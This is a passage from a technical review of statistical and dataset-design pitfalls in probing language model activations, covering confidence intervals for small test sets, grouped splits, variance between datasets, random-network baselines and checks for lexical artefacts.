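The 8 test pairs avoid the problem with training accuracy, but 8 is a very small sample. Suppose a pair counts as correct when the moral sentence gets the higher score, and the probe is right on 7 of the 8. The exact 95 per cent interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is reasonably compatible with this result. Its lower end is the value at which 7 or more correct answers would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

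$$8p^7(1-p) + p^8 = 0.025$$

Seven correct answers on eight pairs is a score of 88 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy $p$ runs from about 0.47 to 0.997. At the lower end, the probability of getting 7 or more correct is 2.5 per cent, and at the upper end, the probability of getting 7 or fewer correct is also 2.5 per cent. The score is therefore compatible with both guessing and near-perfect accuracy.

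All six of Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached 100 per cent at their best layer. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the confidence interval for 16 correct sentences out of 16 extends down to about 0.79. That lower limit is a little too high, because the 16 sentences form 8 pairs, and a probe that gets one sentence in a pair right will often get the other right too. Treating each pair as one observation gives a lower limit of 0.63 for 8 correct out of 8.

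Choosing the best of several layers adds more uncertainty. A probe that guesses gets at least 7 of 8 pairs right 3.5 per cent of the time. With 16 independent guessing probes, at least one would do this well 44 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the figure for 16 layers is lower, but still well above 3.5 per cent.

For measures without a simple formula, researchers usually compute intervals with a bootstrap. They need to resample whole pairs because the two halves of a pair are not independent. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) resampled its 49 pairs 2,000 times, keeping both halves of each, recalculated the score each time, and took the middle 95 per cent of the results. To compare two systems, it used the same draws for both. However, the bootstrap fails on a perfect score, because if a probe gets 8 of 8 right, every resample is also perfect and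 the interval shrinks to a single point.

A bootstrap can show that a test uses too few pairs to give a reliable verdict. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to measure how far apart a model's activations are for two kinds of content, with a pass mark of 3.5. It scored 14 models on three concepts each. In 26 of the 42 results, the 95 per cent interval included the pass mark, so a different set of 16 pairs could easily have reversed the verdict. The scores were also too high on average, because the method chose the direction that best separated those particular pairs.

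### Two scoring errors with pairs

Suppose a researcher shuffles all 80 sentences from 40 pairs and sets aside a fifth of them for testing. For each test sentence, there is an 81 per cent chance (64 in 79) that the other sentence in its pair is in the training set. The two sentences share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. A probe that has memorised "She betrayed the woman" as moral will therefore tend to give "She greeted the woman" a similar score and misclassify it.

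*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) measured the effect with a probe trained on NQ-Swap, a dataset that presents each question with a passage containing the correct answer and again with a false answer substituted into the passage. A random split of the individual texts gave a held-out accuracy of 0.244 at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, far below chance. A grouped split, which keeps both versions of a question on the same side, gave 0.56. The random split caused the below-chance result, but someone who saw only that result might have looked for a reversed direction in the model.

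The same mistake raises scores when related texts tend to share a label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier paper inflated its results by randomly splitting examples when several came from the same source item. The new version splits by question and resamples whole questions to compute its confidence intervals. Grouping by pair is therefore not always enough. If ten pairs use the same template or scenario, all ten should go on the same side of the split.

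The other error comes from reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy, as Burns and colleagues did for CCS. This counts bad luck as success. For a probe that guesses on $n$ independent items, the expected score is about

$$0.5 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

which is 0.54 for 100 items and 0.64 for eight. Combining the two errors is worse still, since Yen's 0.244 would become a respectable 0.756. To avoid this, a researcher can decide which end means "true" on the training data and then keep that decision for the test.

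### Datasets are a sample too

All the intervals so far treat the pairs as a random sample of those the same team would have written with the same method. But the claim usually concerns moral sentences in general, so the dataset is itself a sample of one from the many datasets that different teams could have made.

Psychologists faced a similar problem. An experimenter might test a hundred people on one list of words and then draw conclusions about words in general, although another list could have given a different result. Clark criticised this in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", and Judd, Westfall and Kenny treated it formally for social psychology in 2012. Noël applies the criticism to probing, where a single way of wording the prompts corresponds to the single word list.

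Suppose a team tests a claim on $K$ independent datasets of equal size, with $N$ pairs in total. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation between pairs within a dataset, and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation between the true averages of different datasets. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{K}$$

More pairs reduce only the first term. An invented example has $\sigma_p = 0.4$, the value for a probe that is right on 80 per cent of pairs, and $\sigma_D = 0.08$. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms.

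| Design | Pair term | Dataset term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 240 pairs | 0.00067 | 0.0064 | 0.084 |
| One set of 24,000 pairs | 0.00001 | 0.0064 | 0.080 |
| Five sets of 48 pairs | 0.00067 | 0.0013 | 0.044 |

Collecting a hundred times as many pairs barely reduces the standard error, but dividing the original 240 among five independent datasets nearly halves it. A researcher with one set of 240 would not notice the problem, because a single dataset contains no information about $\sigma_D$, the standard deviation between datasets. A bootstrap over its pairs would give a standard error of about 0.026, less than a third of the true value.

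A standard deviation of 0.08 between datasets is modest compared with the variation in the deception probes, whose AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. The five sets also have to be independent. If one language model writes all of them from the same instructions, they share much of the same dataset error, and using five sets doesn't remove that shared error.

In his study of evaluation awareness, Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models under each of 36 combinations of wordings. Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Much more came from interactions between model and wording, meaning that which model scored highest depended on the wording.

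He then calculated how reliably a study could compare the models if it used $k$ wordings and $n$ sets of items:

$$R = \frac{V_{model}}{V_{model} + V_{noise}}, \qquad V_{noise} = \frac{V_{wording}}{k} + \frac{V_{items}}{n} + \frac{V_{rest}}{kn}$$

$V_{model}$ is the variance between models, $V_{wording}$ and $V_{items}$ are the interactions of model with wording and with items, and $V_{rest}$ is the remaining variance. The result is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between models, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. With one wording and one set of items, it was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

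Even a reliability of 0.541 falls short of the target because the four models hardly differed once Noël averaged over wordings. If they differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough. These figures are rough because they come from only four models. In all three model families he tested, the differences between models depended more on the wording than on the items, but the reliability with one wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

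Adding items helps so little partly because Noël's design puts the same wording around every item. A direction from a single item already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all of them. Manek's questions vary in their wording, and the corresponding cosine was only 0.138, so adding items does help to stabilise the direction for that set.

### How many items are enough

The number of items needed depends on the size of the difference that a researcher wants to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied this for comparisons between two probes. They used McNemar's test, which ignores the items on which both probes are right or both are wrong. If $n_{10}$ is the number that only the first probe gets right and $n_{01}$ the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

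$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n_{10} + n_{01}}$$

In one power analysis, researchers repeatedly drew samples from a large dataset and counted how often a statistical test found a significant difference between two models. This proportion is the test's power, and the usual target is 0.8. 256 test items were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, because their accuracies differed by about 13 percentage points. The difference between BERT and GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, was mostly 3 to 5 points. For that comparison, 1,024 test items were too few, but 4,096 were enough.

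On eight test pairs, the exact version of McNemar's test can give a significant result only if one probe is right on at least six pairs that the other gets wrong, with no pairs going the other way. The losing probe can then be right on at most two pairs. So if a text-only baseline gets three or more of the eight pairs right, even a perfect probe cannot beat it significantly.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a formula for choosing the size of the training set after a small pilot study. The sizes it gave were sufficient but not very practical. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million training items, depending on the pilot. The formula divides by the square of the observed difference, and small differences are estimated poorly from a small pilot. When two probes are equally good, the formula gives enormous dataset sizes even though there is no difference to detect.

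Much larger datasets are now available. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets of minimal pairs on topics such as truth, sycophancy and harmful requests. They trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labelled texts and tested them on 36,000 others. They measured error as one minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For true and false statements, they fitted this formula to the Qwen2.5 models:

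$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

$N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labelled texts, and $B$ is 3,400. $E(N)$ is the lowest error a probe on that model can reach with any number of labels. With a million labels, the probe's error was 0.18 on the model with half a billion parameters and 0.056 on the one with 72 billion. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. To get halfway from guessing to the lowest error, a probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest model and 240 on the largest.

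With few labels, every model was near chance. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.51 for a billion-parameter model and 64 labels. The formula describes a large probe that reads every layer, and Wu and Wei found that a simple linear probe approaches its limit with fewer labels. Even so, the prediction contrasts sharply with the results of Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which reached 100 per cent after training on 64 texts.

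The difference probably lies mostly in the data. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets a probe was already close to its best score with 32 labels, and that simple word counts could often predict the labels. In their own truth dataset, the false half of each pair contains an answer that is true of something else, so the word alone does little to predict the label. The test statements also concern different relations from the training statements, for example birthplaces instead of political parties. A near-perfect score from a few dozen texts is a reason to check whether vocabulary alone predicts the labels, although a probe could also learn a property easily because the model represents it very prominently.

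Even a million labels can't remove the dataset term from the variance, because all the texts in each dataset come from the same procedure. For example, the procedure behind Wu and Wei's truth dataset introduced a small artefact. A classifier that sees one statement at a time can often spot false statements about people's given names by their spelling ("The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Angelo"), and it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these statements. Adding more statements of this type would only make the estimate of the artefact more precise.

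### Why 0.5 is the wrong comparison

Most studies compare a probe with random guessing. This is a weak standard because two groups of texts usually differ in many ways, and a direction unrelated to the property can pick up some of these differences.

Yen tested this on claims that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had extracted from biographies containing a false year. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. A probe trained on NQ-Swap separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. That is weaker evidence than it looks that the probe detects conflicts between a text and the model's memory, because the middle 95 per cent of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91 at the same layer.

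Sampling error can't explain such a wide range. For two groups of this size with no real difference, 95 per cent of scores would lie between about 0.41 and 0.59. The groups must differ systematically along many directions. Yen suggests that the few directions in which activations vary most may separate the groups, but did not test this. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat the random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of generating them.

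A stricter comparison trains the same probe on a network that has the language model's architecture but random weights, and so has learned nothing. It is the equivalent of the 2009 study that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title. That study put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

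One random network isn't enough, because scores vary between random networks. The paper used 100 random networks and calculated a p-value from the number that scored at least as well as the trained model, as Sahoo and colleagues did with random steering directions.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of earlier finding. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but did not significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the trained model than on the random networks by the final layers. But the vectors for the place names already explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location before the first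 layer.

Random networks do so well because they scramble information without destroying it. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews, much as a word-count baseline does. A tie with a random network therefore doesn't prove that the trained model has learned nothing about the property. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that probes for the chemical properties of molecules did almost equally well on a trained network and an untrained one, with differences of at most 0.036. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes did not measure.

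The gap between trained models and random copies can be larger in more recent language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for individual features in Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, and scored them at 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random copies. It used only one random copy of each model, which is risky because random copies can score differently. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of brain recordings and found that two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. The gaps for the language models, 0.16 to 0.19, are larger than those differences, but nobody knows whether random copies of language models vary by the same amount.

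The moral probes pass this test easily. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the six concerns averaged 0.51 on OLMo-2 1B before training and 0.97 after 5,000 training steps, so the model must have learned something that the probes use. But a probe that relies on the similar vectors of related words, such as "betrayed" and "deceived", could show the same rise, so what the model learned need not be morality.

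## How to build and audit a probing dataset

In most of the five cases, the problem came from how the dataset was built. One dataset drew each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, and another contained hardly any negated statements. Researchers building a new probing dataset can avoid many such artefacts by planning for them, and can check for the rest with a few quick tests.

### The property and its rivals

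The researcher first defines the property precisely enough that two people would usually give a new item the same label, then lists other properties that tend to accompany it. For moral content, these include unpleasantness, danger, strong emotion and the presence of a person. Liga and colleagues needed the separate pairs they had written about manners, prudence and taste to show that the attention heads they studied respond to norms in general.

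*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when a dataset lacks a clear definition of what it measures. The paper examines four benchmarks that use paired sentences to measure stereotypes in language technology. The two sentences typically mention different social groups, and a difference in how a system treats them counts as evidence of stereotyping. The benchmarks often did not clearly define "stereotype". Some pairs expressed no meaningful stereotype, some compared groups that aren't real alternatives to each other, and some differed in more than the group mentioned.

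A stereotyping dataset might pair "The Swiss make good watches" with "The Kenyans make good watches". A model that assigns a higher probability to the first sentence may have learned only about the watch industry, so the score has little to do with stereotyping. Even when pairs are minimal and easy to score, researchers have to check that the difference between the sentences is the property the dataset is meant to measure.

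### Matching, crossing and varying

Besides rivals, the researcher needs a list of cues, which are features of the text that could predict the label without involving the property. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) gives a short starting list for answers to questions: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average word length, and how varied the words are. The researcher's list should also include template, source, author and date of writing.

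The two main options for each cue are matching and crossing. Matching gives both classes the same values, such as the same spread of sentence lengths. Crossing makes every value of the cue appear with both labels. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that crosses alarming words with real harm. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person, so the word "kill" doesn't determine the label.

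Crossing every cue soon becomes impractical. With $k$ two-valued cues and a two-valued label, a full design has $2^{k+1}$ cells, so five cues make 64 cells, and even ten items per cell requires 640 items. A sensible compromise is to cross the one or two cues most likely to mislead the probe, as Devbunova did with context and format, and match the rest. Subtracting a confound afterwards is not a substitute, because it also removes the property when the two coincide.

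Minimal pairs have their own drawback because the edit always changes the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proves that editing a biased dataset removes the link between single words and labels only if the edits change the label about half the time (or change every word, which is impractical). The paper then compares two hand-edited datasets. In BoolQ, which contains yes-no questions, edits involving a typical word changed the answer 43 per cent of the time, and hardly any word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In IMDb, which contains film reviews, the edits reversed the verdict every time, and single words predicted it as well as before. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues consider unrealistic for language, so they treat the result as a guideline.

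A researcher could add items that contain the swapped words but have the opposite label. For example, a dataset with the pair "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" could also include the neutral sentence "His smile betrayed his relief" and the non-neutral sentence "She greeted the beggar with a kick".

Writing more items in the same way doesn't help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased author as someone who thinks of an item and sometimes discards it. Suppose the author discards a share $r$ of the negative items that contain "amazing" and tries again. Among the finished items with that word, the share with a positive label will be

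$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

or two thirds if $r$ is 0.5, however many items the author writes. Using several authors helps where their habits differ, but not where they share them, for instance because all of them read the same instructions and examples. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting authors with pictures instead of text, or giving them random words to include.

### Human judges and model judges

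Once the items exist, people who don't know the intended labels should judge them. Language models are a cheap and fast alternative. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) measured how well people and language models each judge the items.

Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. About 20 people had judged each pair. In 19 of the pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as grammatical, so Tang and Qu treated those labels as unsupported. They then drew small panels from the judges and checked how well each panel's verdicts matched those of the remaining judges. Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) validated the same pairs. The table gives percentages.

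| Validator | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Unsupported pairs it flagged | Flagged pairs that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87 | 47 | 16 |
| Majority of three people | 92 | 46 | 26 |
| Majority of five people | 93 | 44 | 32 |
| Models choosing the better sentence | 94–95 | 9–20 | 21–36 |
| Models rating each sentence separately | 81–90 | 38–52 | 9–19 |

Adding more human judges didn't catch more of the bad pairs, but it greatly reduced false alarms. With a single judge, about five in six flagged pairs are fine, so deleting them all would discard good items. The models that chose between the two sentences agreed with the human majority more often than five people did, yet missed at least 80 per cent of the unsupported pairs. This is possible because most labels in BLiMP are right, so a validator that almost never flags a pair will agree with most of them.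 Telling the models which label to check raised the share of unsupported pairs they found to between 28 and 40 per cent, but also produced more false alarms.

The validators were also more likely to flag pairs that people supported when the tested models got those pairs wrong. Tang and Qu added 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, with 12 judges each, and tested ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters on both sets. A model got a pair right if it gave the intended sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu had chosen Gemini's separate ratings in advance as their main filter. Among the pairs that people supported, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95 per cent interval 15.8 to 22.1). Accuracy was lower on the flagged pairs in all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator. Removing everything the filter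 flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with the prompts, filter and criteria fixed beforehand. The flagged pairs were again harder by 13.4 points (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal did.

Part of this effect is not specific to model validators. Pairs that a single person flagged were also harder, by 13.7 points in the English and French data, presumably because contested sentences are difficult for everyone. The gap was larger for all seven model validators in those data, but in Dutch it was clearly larger for only one. Filtering by the human verdicts also raised scores. The model filter raised them by 3.4 points more in French and by about the same amount in English and Dutch. The ranking of the ten models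 hardly changed. Tang and Qu suspect that validators and tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, but they did not test this.

None of these sets was built for probing, and a grammar benchmark measures a model's preferences rather than its activations, but the risk plausibly extends to probing. A researcher who wants to separate what is true from what a model rates as plausible needs items on which the two differ, and filtering with a model would tend to remove those items. Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them, which still saves most of the work.

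### Items that a model writes

Language models now write and check many probing datasets, and their prose has a recognisable style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that earlier detectors identified machine-written text from stylistic features with 81 to 98 per cent accuracy. If people write one class of examples and a model writes the other, a probe can therefore separate the classes by style alone.

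Namjoo and colleagues found extreme cases when they trained a simple classifier on their six surface features alone. In HaluEval QA, a model-generated set of correct and invented answers, the invented ones average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.973 without seeing the questions. It reached 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with false ones that a model wrote. Length alone gave 0.710 there, so the true and false conclusions also differed in other surface features.

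Having the same model write both classes reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) used a model to write search queries with different political leanings in the same sentence frames, but warns that the model may still give the two sides different styles, such as in how formal they are or how much they assume. The study therefore also used real queries, which don't have the model's writing habits but differ in topic, and relied on results that held in both sets.

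Models also repeat themselves, which makes a dataset effectively smaller than it looks and can inflate the held-out score. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) checked for this by comparing the sets of five-word sequences in two texts, $A$ and $B$. It counted the texts as near-duplicates if

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.80$$

and found that only 0.05 per cent of its items qualified. This check works poorly on short sentences. A ten-word sentence contains six five-word sequences, and changing its fifth word alters five of them. The original and the edited version then share one sequence out of eleven, a score of 0.09, although they are obviously the same sentence with one word replaced. For minimal pairs, it makes more sense to blank out the swapped words and compare what remains.

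Using the model under study, or a close relative, to generate the dataset creates another problem. When asked for true and false statements, the generator can only write ones that it believes to be true or false. If the researcher then discards its mistakes, truth and the model's belief coincide on every remaining item, so the researcher can't tell which of the two a probe trained on those items tracks. A generator from another family is safer, though different models may share many beliefs.

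The cleanest design has no model-written items in the test set. *CG-Probes* (2026) trained probes to grade patients' queries for safety risks, but the real logs contained only 30 queries of the most serious grade. The team reserved all 30 for evaluation and had a model rewrite other real queries as training examples. They also put each cluster of similar queries entirely in either the training set or the test set. The probes' agreement with clinicians (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.65 and 0.81 on two safety scales, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 between oncologists. The rewriting model's style can't have inflated these scores because the test queries came from patients.

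Researchers should record every item's source, author or generator, prompt, template, edits and judges' votes. They can then check whether the label can be predicted from how the item was made. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) gave a classifier only such information about its dialogues, including source dataset and template family, and none of their text. The classifier scored a macro-averaged F1, which weights all classes equally, of 0.99 out of 1.

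A record also shows when two datasets are not independent. Namjoo and colleagues point out that 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples in HaluBench come from HaluEval QA, with their original labels. Anyone who tried to replicate a finding from one dataset on the other would mostly be testing the same items, with the same difference in length.

### Six checks on a finished set

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
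|---|---|---|
| Single-word test | A common word that predicts the label | Rare words, and weak cues that add up |
| Text-only baseline | Any combination of cues in the words it counts | Text left out of the baseline, and words related in meaning |
| Probe on the input embeddings | Related words that share a label | Word order and context |
| Classifier or probe for source and length | Shortcuts in how the team built the dataset | Anything nobody recorded |
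| Control task with random labels | A probe that can memorise words | An artefact that predicts the real labels |
| Held-out words and templates | Dependence on particular words or templates | Cues that all the templates share |

Gardner and colleagues' single-word test is the quickest. If a word says nothing about the label, about half of the items that contain it should be positive. For a word in $n$ items, of which a share $p$ are positive, the test computes

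$$z = \frac{p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 40 items and 30 of them are positive. Then $p$ is 0.75, the denominator is 0.079, and $z$ is about 3.2. That would be strong evidence of a cue if this were the only word tested and it had been chosen in advance. But a dataset may contain 1,000 different words, and about one of them would reach such a value by chance. Dividing the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction) raises the required $z$ to about 3.89. The word would need at least 33 positive items to reach that value.

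The test has little power in small datasets. A word that occurs $n$ times, always in positive items, has a $z$ of $\sqrt{n}$, so it needs at least 16 occurrences to exceed 3.89. If forty incriminating verbs appeared six times each, only in positive items, the test would flag none of them, although together they could predict every label.

A text-only baseline combines such cues. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both a classifier trained on the prompt's text and always guessing the more common label. A weak text classifier makes this test too easy to pass. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. On XSTest, Tsatsos got 0.679 from single words and 0.728 from short sequences of characters.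 Researchers should therefore try several kinds of text classifier and compare the probe with the best one.

The margin also depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which leaves little for a probe to add. On sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and the probe reached 0.97. An average can hide similar differences within one dataset. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that probes for steps in a model's reasoning beat classifiers that used only the text overall, but the text classifiers were slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, because models word these steps in formulaic ways.

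A more demanding version of this check uses items whose wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify what abilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The accuracy of a classifier based on word counts fell from 83 to 39 per cent, and that of the probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94 to 60. The probe's lead grew from 11 to 22 points, so it must use information that word counts miss. But its 34-point drop suggests that much of its original accuracy also depended on cues in the wording.

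When a baseline scores too high, the researcher can rewrite items or remove them. Namjoo and colleagues removed items from TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. Their six-feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 on its 790 pairs, mainly because true answers contain more negations. They repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to this pattern and refitted the classifier, then restored any pairs that did no harm. On the remaining 476 pairs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.528.

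To see whether this mattered, they trained truth classifiers on the activations or sentence vectors of nine models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of true ones. Training on the cleaned set instead of the full one significantly raised accuracy for five of the nine models. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 27 to 45 per cent, still below chance. On 131 pairs with natural wording, the choice of training set made no significant difference.

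Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a low AUROC on this audit doesn't mean the data are clean. Other features may still predict the label, and so may the six features themselves. When the researchers trained the six-feature classifier on the cleaned pairs, it still chose the false answer in all 131 reversed pairs, so some of the old pattern evidently remained.

Word counts also miss links between related words, which the model's input embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer) can capture. Training the usual probe on these embeddings shows how well it can do from vocabulary alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran this check on a task with ten emotions, where guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Word counts reached 54.6 per cent, the input embeddings 54.5 and the best layer 63.6. Most of the probe's accuracy was thus available from vocabulary, and the model's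 processing added about nine points. The researcher should average the embeddings over the whole text. If the probe reads only the last token and every prompt ends in the same word, that token's input embedding is identical for all items, and the baseline will score at chance however many cues the text contains.

Source and length need two separate tests. The first is a classifier that sees only the source, or only the length, which shows whether that cue predicts the label. On XSTest, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, about chance, so it could not have helped a probe. The second is a probe trained to predict the source from activations, which shows whether the activations encode it. They nearly always do, so a high score is a concern only when the source also predicts the label.

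### Random labels and held-out words

A control task tests the probe more than the dataset. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with part-of-speech tags such as noun and verb. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the random one selectivity. These are the results for ELMo, an early language model:

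| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network memorises much better, so its tiny advantage on the real tags is unimpressive. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify.

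Two later papers question what the random score means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible system for the control task would only memorise each word's tag, so the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that seemed, from other evidence, to learn little by itself, but it still scored 74 per cent on random tags. A high control score may therefore mean that the activations identify words very clearly, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

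For a set of minimal pairs, the equivalent would be to give each swapped verb a random label and test the probe on new sentences with the same verbs. A control task can also target another specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would still produce the right answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have relied on position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

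Shuffling all the labels is simpler but much less informative. *From Encoding to Generation* reports 10.6 per cent accuracy with shuffled labels, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This is some evidence against errors in the code, such as test labels leaking into training. But the test cannot detect artefacts, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to any artefact as thoroughly as their link to the property.

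The last step of the audit is to hold out words and templates. The researcher removes every item containing a given word, trains the probe on the rest and tests it on the removed items, then repeats this for other words and for whole templates. Tsatsos ran this kind of test on XSTest, each time holding out one type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. A probe can't do well on such a test by memorising words, but it can still rely on anything that all the templates share.

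### An audit of seventeen datasets

Grammar probes are the fullest example of how an audit can change a conclusion. In edge probing, a probe takes a model's vectors for one or two parts of a sentence and predicts a grammatical or semantic label. For example, it might label "Met" as a noun in "The Met is closing soon". Such probes had sometimes done almost as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, and many researchers attributed this to the probes learning the task themselves. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined the data instead.

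They first counted the test items that also appeared in the training data with only one label. A probe can get these right by remembering the word. The share of such items ranged from 3 to 98 per cent across their 17 datasets. They then removed these items from the test data and rescored the same probes, both on trained models and on copies with random weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent for linear probes on BERT. The scores on the full test sets were calculated from the relative drops they report.

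| Dataset | Items removed | Full set: trained | Full set: random | Filtered: trained | Filtered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003) | 87 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Parts of speech (English Web Treebank) | 90 | 94.4 | 63.5 | 79.7 | 25.9 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| What a pronoun refers to (DPR) | 29 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

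On names, the trained model's lead grew from 14 to 34 points. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random network lost more than the trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased test items largely caused the earlier near-ties, and that the more elaborate probes others had proposed as a remedy may be unnecessary.

The random network's fall is expected, since the filter removed the items for which recognising the word was enough. The trained model's result is more informative, because it kept most of its accuracy on new or ambiguous words, which requires information from the context. The filter probably also changed the mix of labels. It removes common words such as "the", which are never names, so a probe that always answers "not a name" would also lose accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra had this problem with a dataset in which 78 per cent of the answers were negative. Linear probes scored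 higher after filtering until the researchers balanced the labels.

The last two rows of the table show no such change. The method may be responsible, since it averages the vectors of the two words before the probe sees them. For vectors $a$ and $b$, a linear probe then computes

$$w^\top \frac{a + b}{2} = \frac{w^\top a + w^\top b}{2}$$

which scores the two words separately and adds the results, so it cannot compare them directly. With a nonlinear probe, BERT did beat its random copy on the filtered items, by 87 to 80 per cent on grammatical links and by 60 to 50 on pronouns.

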